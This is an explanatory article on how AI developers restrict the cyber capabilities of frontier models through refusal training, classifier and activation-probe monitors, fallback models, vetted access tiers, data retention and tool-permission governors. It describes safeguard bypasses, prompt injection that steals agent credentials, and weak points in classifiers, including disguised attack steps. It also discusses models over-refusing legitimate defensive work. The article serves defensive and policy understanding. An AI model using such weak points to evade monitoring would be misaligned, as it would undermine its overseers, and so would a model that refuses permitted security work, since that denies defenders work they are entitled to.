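On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using the models. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

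Anthropic tested other models on the same vulnerabilities to find out how serious the bypass was. It reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify all of them, and that every model tested, even the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, and at least some outsiders could have repeated the comparison.

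If Anthropic is right, the wide margin added to the alarm. Fable 5's classifiers blocked work that other companies' models did freely, so getting Fable 5 to do that work counted as defeating its safeguards. An outsider who sees a block fail can't easily tell whether it was protecting anything important.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, even though it thought the targeted behaviour posed little danger. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

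With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again narrowed the range of requests that its cyber safeguards block. It told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, on average. In June, it had told Axios that it was starting out conservatively and working to improve (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop comes from the decision to allow vulnerability searches. Searches that the classifier was meant to block under the July rules became acceptable in September, so the number of interventions can fall without the classifier getting any better at telling attackers from defenders.

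Classifiers still block some harmless work. Anthropic's July list classifies taking malware apart as benign, but its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, warns that the classifiers on the company's general models may interrupt malware analysis. Security professionals whose work is blocked can apply to have the classifiers relaxed.

### Refusal training

Developers normally use more than one method to enforce categories like these. The oldest method is to train the model to refuse. The developer writes a policy, collects examples of requests it allows and requests it forbids, and trains the model until its answers match the policy.

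Anthropic's rule for vulnerability searches depends on what other models can find, but OpenAI's depends partly on how much of the work a person directs, so it directly affects autonomous security agents. GPT-5.6's policy allows cybersecurity education, debugging, the automation of a company's security operations and "human-led" searches for vulnerabilities in code. It prohibits advanced malware development and some dual-use work, including long-running autonomous vulnerability research and chained exploits against other people's live systems.

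OpenAI reports that training improved the model's adherence to this policy. On test requests drawn from real use, the score rose from 0.928 out of 1 for GPT-5.5 to 0.981 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on artificial requests it rose from 0.975 to 0.998. These scores don't show how often the model refuses legitimate requests. If a test penalized only unsafe answers, a model that refused every security question would do very well on it. OpenAI published a separate score for avoiding refusals of benign biology requests, but gave no such score alongside the cybersecurity results.

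Refusal training needs no extra software while the model runs. The model can also take the whole conversation into account and give a partial answer, such as explaining how a flaw works without writing the exploit. But the model is still able to hack, and anyone who persuades it to ignore its training can use that ability. Changing the policy may also require more training, which is slower than adjusting a filter.

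### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier doesn't depend on the main model to refuse requests. Besides requests and outputs, it can read the main model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Certain patterns in the activations tend to appear when the model is working on a particular subject, and a small program called a probe can learn to recognize them.

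Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage screening process. A probe first checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate, larger language model trained to recognize harmful exchanges. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This saves money because the larger model processes only the traffic the probe flags. However, the larger model never receives harmful requests that the probe misses, so the probe has to be fairly easy to trigger.

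Anthropic built the training data from examples of harmful exchanges, which it altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, since these make widespread abuse possible.

OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 is similar. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a model trained to reason about safety rules then examines them and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses of the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor activations while the model is writing. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the output while another check runs, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

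OpenAI measured how much high-risk activity this system caught on a deliberately difficult set of examples, many of them borderline. It caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, compared with 94.8% of the biology cases. It caught 74.9% of the cybersecurity cases when it read only the prompts and 79.8% when it read only the model's output, so reading both helped a little. These figures don't describe ordinary traffic, where many cases would be easier, and OpenAI didn't publish a false-positive rate with them.

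The classifier misses roughly a fifth of hard cases, but OpenAI argues that a single success helps an attacker little, because an attack requires an agent to complete dozens or hundreds of steps. If the classifier examined 20 steps of an attack and each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, the whole attack would get through about once in a million attempts. In practice the chances may be far from independent, because a disguise that gets one step past the classifier may well work on the next. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

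Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits, are consistent with the idea that long attacks are easier to catch. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. Anthropic doesn't say how much useful work the model had done by then. It may have only read code, or it may already have done some of the hardest reasoning. The attempts were also undisguised, so the result doesn't show how the safeguards would perform against someone trying to hide the purpose of the work.

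### Refusals and filters as separate layers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) gives an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. It describes an internal test of how often models respond to requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining extra privileges on a machine.

With its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests. The same model completed 2.0% when OpenAI tested it as offered to approved defenders, without the system-level filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for security specialists, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

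Removing the filters added half a percentage point, or one request in 200. Switching to the retrained model added another 93 points. The model's own refusals therefore accounted for nearly all the blocking in this kind of work, and a penetration tester who got the filters lifted would hardly notice the difference.

The filters can still make a difference. When a model refuses a request, a filter has almost nothing left to stop, so the test mostly leaves open what would happen if someone talked the model out of refusing. The filters also affect requests that the model is willing to answer. OpenAI acknowledges that they can block legitimate defensive work, and that lifting them helps with tasks such as investigating incidents and managing vulnerabilities. A provider may only need to lift the filters to help incident responders, but it also has to change the model to help penetration testers.

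OpenAI's biology safeguards illustrate why a provider would use both model refusals and classifiers. The company trains the two separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests. If both learned from the same examples, a request disguised in a way those examples don't cover might get past both.

GPT-5.5-Cyber's result also suggests that refusals are hard to remove selectively. OpenAI meant the model for approved security work, but it turned down more than two requests in five, and researchers complained about the refusals. Many defenders report high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

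One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and reads a browser's saved cookies, which can give someone access to another person's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber began to provide it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber declined, as did Sol, both with and without filters. Anthropic's prohibited list includes programs that steal saved logins. The two companies' general models may refuse this request similarly under their rules, but OpenAI was willing to train a specialist model to answer it, even though many people would assume it came from a thief.

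OpenAI chose the requests, ran the test and published only a handful of examples, so outsiders can't check whether the requests are typical of professional work. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 95.0% measures how often it responded, and those responses can contain exploits that don't work. Even so, an unusual choice of requests can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.0% and 95.0%, because all four configurations faced the same test.

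### Falling back to a weaker model

A flagged request can go to another model instead of ending the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a request that Fable 5's classifiers flag goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice of the switch. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI lets users retry a request blocked on GPT-5.6 with a less capable model.

The fallback makes false positives less harmful. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets an answer from a slightly worse model, which is usually much better than no answer. The developer can therefore set a wider safety margin. In the hypothetical example above, the 49,950 blocked requests would be much less troubling if most of them still received a good reply.

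How much the user loses depends on the task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5, without safeguards, to Opus 4.8 on several tests. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the model must reproduce a known weakness in open-source software from a general description. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%. In another test, the models had to turn crashes in an older version of Firefox into working exploits, with some of the browser's protections absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

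Opus 4.8 is a good fallback for this purpose because it is nearly as good as the stronger model at locating a known weakness, which defenders often need to do, but far worse at building an exploit. Developers can't count on every pair of models differing in this way.

Anthropic did not publish separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, but concluded from the classifiers' consistent performance that the model was about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.8. This reasoning is sound if the classifiers catch hacking work early, but the 27-turn average on ExploitBench gives some reason for doubt. An attacker might make useful progress with the stronger model and then continue with the weaker one.

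The fallback model needs its own limits. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 for dual-use security work only with access through its verification programme, so if an unverified tester's request moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 may refuse it too. Switching models in the middle of a job can also cause trouble for an agent, because the stronger model may have made a plan that the weaker one can't carry out. If the harness doesn't record the switch, the operator may not know why the agent suddenly got worse.

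### Reducing the ability itself

Refusals, classifiers and fallbacks all try to control access to a model's hacking skill without removing it. A developer could instead try to produce a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models, whose users can remove the other limits.

Anthropic tried a version of this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, shortly after withholding Mythos Preview. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, but it didn't describe its method or claim that it worked.

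Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Munera (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.7 Drops with Built-In Cyber Safeguards*, calls this gap intentional, but the scores alone don't establish that. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable than Mythos Preview, so it would probably have scored lower even if Anthropic hadn't tried to limit its hacking ability. Opus 4.7 is still strong on this benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.4, which Munera lists at 66.3%.

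The previous model, Opus 4.6, makes a better comparison, but its score is uncertain. Anthropic's launch chart for Opus 4.7 lists Opus 4.6 at 73.8%, which would mean that cyber ability fell very slightly while most other abilities improved, roughly as expected from a successful reduction. But *Section 3*, a web summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 only 67%, which would mean that Opus 4.7 improved by about six points. Different test conditions might explain the discrepancy. The evidence that Anthropic reduced Opus 4.7's hacking ability is therefore weak, and even the launch chart shows only a small effect.

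Anthropic reports that it avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but that Opus 5 still became substantially better at hacking as its general capabilities improved. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind at exploiting them.

This comparison is more informative than the CyberGym one because Opus 5 is close to Fable 5, and therefore to Mythos 5, in ordinary programming. On one coding benchmark, it scored within 0.5% of Fable 5's best. A general difference in skill can't easily explain why Opus 5 was so much worse at exploits, so the choice of training tasks may well have made a difference. But the two models differ in other ways too, and nobody has published a version of Opus 5 with cyber training, which would be the proper comparison.

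Leaving tasks out of training seems to limit a model's ability to write exploits more than its ability to find vulnerabilities. A plausible reason is that finding a flaw, like debugging, requires understanding what a program does and noticing where it goes wrong. Building a reliable exploit for a modern browser takes specialized techniques that rarely come up in ordinary work. A developer can leave those techniques out of training without making the model a worse programmer, though a capable enough model could work them out for itself.

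Machine unlearning is a more aggressive approach. The developer trains a finished model further to remove particular knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. For hacking, this runs into the same overlap between attack and defense. Removing the model's understanding of how programs mishandle memory also removes its ability to fix those mistakes, and if the developer removes only facts about particular attacks, a capable agent with internet access can look them up. To show convincingly that a skill is gone and not just hidden, a test would have to check whether a modest amount of new training brings it back.

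## Vetting users and granting access by tier

Refusals and filters can't reliably separate a penetration tester from a thief, because a prompt doesn't show whether the target's owner has agreed to the work. The provider therefore has to learn something about the person asking.

Vetting gives a provider only indirect evidence that a test is authorized. The provider can check that a testing firm exists, that its staff hold recognized certificates and that someone there will answer for what the accounts do, but it doesn't normally see the contract for each test. It assumes that a verified firm has more to lose from an illegal break-in than an anonymous customer does, and it knows whom to cut off if one happens. Providers also want defenders to have these models early. In its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders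 faster than adversaries can adapt.

### The Cobalt Strike precedent

Sellers of penetration-testing software vetted their customers long before AI agents existed. The American company Fortra, for example, screens buyers before it sells them a licence for Cobalt Strike. Testers use the program to imitate a skilled intruder by controlling machines they have already broken into.

Screening buyers didn't keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, because people removed the licence protection from older versions and passed copies around. Ransomware gangs and state-backed groups used these copies. In April 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health sector, to disrupt servers running cracked copies. Microsoft linked ransomware associated with those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

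In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led a police operation that flagged 690 internet addresses running unlicensed copies, and hosting companies took down 593 of them, according to Europol. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The clean-up seems to have worked fairly well, but a few leaks had created a problem that took courts, police forces and hosting companies in many countries to address.

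Unlike a Cobalt Strike customer, a hosted model's customer never receives a copy. The customer's agent sends requests to the provider's computers, and the provider can stop answering them. Vetting should therefore work better for a hosted model, as long as nobody steals the model's parameters. The weak point is the login, because someone who takes over a vetted customer's account gets every ability the provider allowed that customer.

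### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. Researchers and security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Even approved users could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests.

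In April, OpenAI named the first organizations to sign up. Many were large banks, such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, or security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) bases the scheme on the principle that defenders should have broad access, but that it should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

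OpenAI put this into practice more fully in August, when it divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red. OpenAI describes the levels as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | Models and safeguards | Intended work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with the usual safeguards | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching |
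| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, incident response |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on more general models, plus the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |

For a penetration tester, the step from Blue to Red matters most, because GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue completed only 2% of the advanced attack requests in OpenAI's August test.

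A tier doesn't have the same effect on every model. The Blue tier reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards. A Blue customer may have to choose between a stronger model that refuses more and a weaker one that refuses less. OpenAI is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers, so the restriction on that model may be temporary.

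GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in early November 2026, requires approval in addition to Red. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the model's first users and reports that OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks. A gradual release lets OpenAI see how a few customers use a Critical model before thousands of people have it.

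OpenAI also added identity and account-security requirements for the new model and made it check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop.

### Identity checks, hardware keys and approved networks

Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and verify their identity. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and SecurityBrief Asia reports that the company is tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

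OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organizations. After an organization fills in a form, Persona, a verification company, contacts it to complete a Know Your Business check, the business equivalent of an identity check. OpenAI then checks the organization's eligibility and suitability itself. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

These checks establish who opened the account, but not who uses it later. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one physical security key. The key holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything reusable. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't satisfy the rule. Users must also turn on a setting that disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI announced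 in August that the key requirement would begin on 1 September, and its help pages gave existing users until 1 October to comply.

Hardware keys suit people better than agents, because an agent working overnight has nobody there to touch the key. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes a dilemma for access through the API (the interface that programs use to reach a model). If that access depends on a hardware key, a person has to complete the login by hand at least once, which can interrupt automated work. If later requests don't need the key, an attacker who steals the logged-in session can use the model without it.

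OpenAI requires organizations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red, so that staff log in through the company's own system. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from network addresses that the organization has registered, so a stolen API key won't work from any other address. This restriction does little against an intruder already inside the organization's network, since requests from there come from an approved address.

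OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Its Cyber Abuse Policy also covers dual-use activity "in excess of granted authorization". In the ticket-shop example, an honest tester whose agent tries the payment processor's key could therefore break the policy without intending to.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic was much more selective at first. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and shared the model privately through an initiative called Project Glasswing. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model it announced on 30 September, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. A restricted launch keeps the number of users small, but testing firms that want to join need to know what they have to prove.

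Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program publishes its requirements. Until October 2026, it had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. An independent researcher can therefore apply to use a family of models that Anthropic had shared only privately in April.

Anthropic gives these terms:

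| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, imitating known attackers | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Applicants | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
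| User limit | None by default; an individual's approval covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, election interference, damage in the physical world and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that the models may still refuse some permitted work.

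Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organizations also declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant authentication and bans long-lived API keys.

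Red Team Access requires evidence that attacking systems is the applicant's real job. An established testing firm needs just one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these must provide everything on another list:

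- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months

An in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, must prove that the employer runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

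These requirements would deter most opportunists, but they vary in strength. CREST examines the firms it accredits, whereas a credit for finding one flaw shows only that somebody at the firm found it. Agents are making such flaws easier to find, so the credit will probably become weaker evidence. The one-year rule would only modestly hinder a patient criminal group, which could register a front company and wait. Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets the criteria, so a reviewer can still reject an applicant who seems suspicious.

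Anthropic also asks applicants to attest that they carry out background checks, use devices their organization controls and restrict outgoing network traffic. It mostly takes their word for this. If a declaration is false, Anthropic has grounds to act later, but the customer's network is no safer in the meantime.

Specialized Access is for authorized testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Operating such a system isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test these systems and explain which tasks they can't complete with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application in depth. Anthropic doesn't say which agencies take part or whether they can veto an applicant, but a foreign electricity company that applies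 can expect the US government to have a part in the decision.

### One model with different limits

Approval makes an organization eligible for a tier, but an administrator still has to decide which people and agents will use it. In Anthropic's Console, where developers manage API access, the administrator attaches the grant to a workspace, which has its own members and credentials, and on Claude Enterprise, to a custom role. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft link their cloud accounts or projects and turn on the tier there.

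Suppose the firm testing the ticket shop runs two agents on the same Mythos model. One attacks client systems from a workspace with Red Team Access, and the other answers questions from office staff in an ordinary workspace. If each agent prompts the model to write an exploit for the shop's old login component, the model should write it only for the first, because only that agent's credentials belong to a workspace with Red Team Access.

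This arrangement limits the damage if someone hijacks the office agent. Hidden instructions in an incoming email might cause it to ask for an exploit, but they can't add Red Team Access to its workspace. The firm loses this protection if it runs both agents with the same credentials. Anthropic prevents the most careless version of this mistake by not allowing Red Team Access to be granted on the default workspace.

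OpenAI similarly lets an organization's owner enable Daybreak for particular API projects, though not for default projects. In ChatGPT and Codex, the owner grants access to chosen roles. Codex users who sign in with ChatGPT must then turn on Daybreak before making a request, and programs using the API can specify the tier in each request. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that doesn't specify Daybreak gets the standard safeguards, even if it comes from an approved project. The same agent can therefore work with standard safeguards while it reads documentation and with fewer refusals while it tests an exploit.

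Some plans don't allow this separation. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization. A small firm that chooses the plan for its simplicity might not realize that its receptionist will have the same cyber permissions as its incident responders.

### A testing firm's path to a working agent

Suppose the firm the ticket shop hired has twelve employees, is three years old and has no accreditation. It wants an agent built on Claude that can try exploits against clients' websites, so it needs Red Team Access.

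The firm must first decide which Anthropic account to use, because approval doesn't carry over between organizations, and Claude and Claude Console accounts count as separate organizations. It chooses a Console account. An administrator completes the business verification, describes the firm's work and supplies the evidence expected of a smaller firm, including two testers' certificates and a redacted report from a recent job. The administrator also names the testing team and confirms that the firm has the required security controls.

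If the firm already meets the conditions for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that tier while it reviews the rest. The agent can then help analyze malware or check reported flaws, but the firm has to wait for approval before using it for penetration tests.

Once Anthropic approves Red Team Access, the administrator creates a workspace for the testing team and turns on the grant. Only people named as part of that team can join. Every organization administrator also takes up a seat, including those who never run a test. A firm with 72 testers and four separate administrators would use 76 seats, one over the limit of 75. All its workspaces would then lose their special access until it removed someone.

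The workspace stays inactive until its settings meet Anthropic's requirements. In its application checklist, Anthropic asks Red Team customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, but in its set-up instructions it tells them to turn keys off. The firm can satisfy both by using Workload Identity Federation, which Anthropic recommends. The machine running the agent then proves its identity through the system that manages it and receives a temporary credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key in the harness.

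The agent now works, but the firm still may not use it on the ticket shop. Approval for a tier covers only internal use, meaning work on the firm's own systems and independent bug hunting. For client work, the firm needs a second approval, as a "managed service". It must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. If both reviews met their targets, the firm would wait roughly three weeks in total.

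Under this approval, the firm's staff operate the agent and review everything before it goes to the client. The ticket shop receives a finished report and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. To sell the shop a website where the shop's own staff could direct the agent, the firm would need approval for an "unconstrained product", which Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for. Anthropic does consider more limited defensive products, but only with Defense Access and data retention. Serving clients without the right approval breaks the programme's terms and can lead to removal.

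Without the rule about raw output, a criminal could use a simple way around the vetting: pose as a client, hire an approved firm and receive exploits directly from the agent. Human review makes this harder if the reviewers look at what they are sending rather than just clicking through a long queue.

OpenAI's rules would be less clear for the firm. Red explicitly covers penetration testing, and OpenAI allows tests on other people's systems if the tester has explicit permission. But OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use. OpenAI directs customers with outside clients to its Daybreak partner programme, whose first members included testing specialists such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains that these partners can build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into their services while keeping direct access to the model for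 themselves. A twelve-person firm should get a written answer from OpenAI on whether its client work is allowed before using a Red agent on a client's systems.

Neither provider's approval is specific to the ticket shop, so the firm still has to tell the agent the client's scope and enforce it, for example with a permission profile.

### Monitoring after approval

A customer who passes every check may later turn dishonest or hire someone who does, so providers continue to monitor approved users. They need more than one request to judge what someone is doing. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which a user asks questions that each look ordinary alone, about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

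Anthropic stores business customers' data, including conversations, for 30 days when they use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the policy would be unpopular with customers who expected it to keep no data, but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

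The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention by default, so that Anthropic's staff can review activity that automated systems flag as suspicious. Exempt organizations can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. A firm that tests clients' systems should therefore tell them that Anthropic may hold details of their unpatched flaws. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support staff review of flagged activity, so Anthropic currently limits the programme there to exempt organizations.

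OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. Customers that qualify for zero data retention can have their prompts and the model's responses left out of these logs, but they have to request this separately from Daybreak approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally also requires API projects with zero retention to use a system called Private Safety Processing.

This system looks for patterns across conversations, so it still needs them to be stored, but OpenAI's employees can't read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls and that automated software examines related interactions together. If the software finds a risk, it sends the customer the full alert and OpenAI only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether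 to restrict the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations.

An alert that gives OpenAI only a category and a severity may be hard to interpret when it concerns an approved penetration tester. A high-severity alert about exploit development could mean that someone is attacking a hospital, or that the tester is doing the work for which OpenAI granted Red access. A human reviewer with the full conversation might find the client's name and the agreed scope, or notice that they are missing. Without the conversation, OpenAI has to ask the customer. This works well if the customer is honest and an employee or thief is misusing the account. If the customer is the attacker, it can withhold the evidence or invent an explanation, though OpenAI can still suspend it.

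Zero retention is also conditional. OpenAI may withdraw the option from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people review them. Anthropic is developing its own option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organizations store data in cloud infrastructure they control.

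### Stolen credentials and withdrawn access

Someone who steals a vetted customer's credentials gets that customer's access tier. The provider has already verified the customer's identity, and the thief's requests may resemble the customer's normal work. Help Net Security lists protections against stolen credentials among the safeguards OpenAI added or strengthened for GPT-6 Cyber.

Replacing API keys every week limits how long a thief can use one, but it could still leave an agent enough time for several attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the Zero Energy range with its safeguards off. An agent with similar abilities could complete about ten such attacks, one after another, in the 168 hours before a new key expired. Approved network addresses and temporary machine credentials therefore offer much better protection than weekly replacement alone. Monitoring also has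 to be fast enough to interrupt an attack, since a review days later may come after the thief has finished.

Attackers can also steal credentials through prompt injection. If the agent can read the credential that the harness uses to reach the model, hidden instructions on a target website might cause the agent to send it to an attacker. Operators should keep the credential where the agent's shell can't reach it.

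A provider can withdraw access over policy violations or problems with account security. Anthropic can review, narrow or end a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI can remove individual users who turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. OpenAI says fixing the problem doesn't automatically restore access. The user has to verify their identity again and may be rejected after a new review. A researcher who loses their only key during an incident could be without the model for days, because account recovery alone includes a 48-hour wait.

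Providers can also make mistakes when they grant access. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The company hasn't said that any of them were impostors, so the fault may have harmed only honest users. Still, a hardware key on one of these accounts would protect the login of someone OpenAI had not properly verified.

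The Verge Today reports that a few unauthorized parties gained access to Claude Mythos while Anthropic was sharing it only through Project Glasswing. The report doesn't identify which control failed, so it is difficult to learn much from the case. If the outsiders used a partner's stolen login, the natural response would be to require hardware keys and approved networks. If someone at a partner organization deliberately shared access, those controls might have worked as intended and still let the outsiders in, so seat limits and monitoring would matter more. If Anthropic made a mistake in its own permissions, vetting and security on the partners' side could not have kept them out.

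## Setting tool permissions and fixed rules for each agent

An access tier isn't specific to one client, so a testing firm has to enforce each client's scope itself. It can do this with a governor, a component outside the model that checks each action against rules before the agent takes it.

### How a governor works

Suppose the agent testing the ticket shop wants to scan one of the shop's servers. With a governor in place, the harness doesn't run the model's request straight away:

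1. The model requests a tool and gives its arguments, such as a scan of a particular address.
2. The harness passes the request to the governor, along with facts such as the time and which agent made the request.
3. The governor compares the request with its rules. It then allows the request, denies it or holds it for a person to decide.
4. The harness runs the action if the governor allows it. Otherwise it tells the model the reason, and the model can try something else.

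The governor doesn't need to determine why the model requested the scan, because an out-of-scope scan breaks the same rule whether the agent misunderstood the scope or followed instructions an attacker hid on a web page.

This idea predates AI agents. In 1972, James Anderson's computer security study for the US Air Force described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file or device. Programs must not be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly. An agent can easily break the first two conditions. A tool that a user connects separately may bypass the governor, and an agent that can edit the file containing its own rules can tamper with them.

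Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, under which each program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. They also recommended denying access by default, so that a missing rule blocks legitimate work instead of letting an intruder in.

In 2007, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a similar component, an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, which would sit between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. It would permit lethal force only if the laws of war didn't prohibit it and the robot's orders required it. The hard part was getting the facts these rules depended on, such as whether the person in view was a combatant. A governor for a security agent has a milder version of this problem. It can easily check that a server's address is on a list, but the address doesn't show who owns the server.

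### Switching on hacking tools for one agent at a time

Under least privilege, an agent that only looks for servers should not have exploits. An operator can enforce this by dividing hacking tools into modules and enabling each one only for the agents that need it. Common modules are scanning, exploitation, credential use and persistence (leaving behind a program or account that lets an intruder return).

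The firm testing the ticket shop might split the work among three agents:

| Agent | Scanning | Exploitation | Credential use | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapper, which finds servers and services | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Web tester, which tries out suspected flaws | Assigned server only | On | Two test accounts | Off |
| Report writer | Off | Off | Off | Off |

Persistence is off for all three because the shop wants to know whether someone can get in, not how long they could stay.

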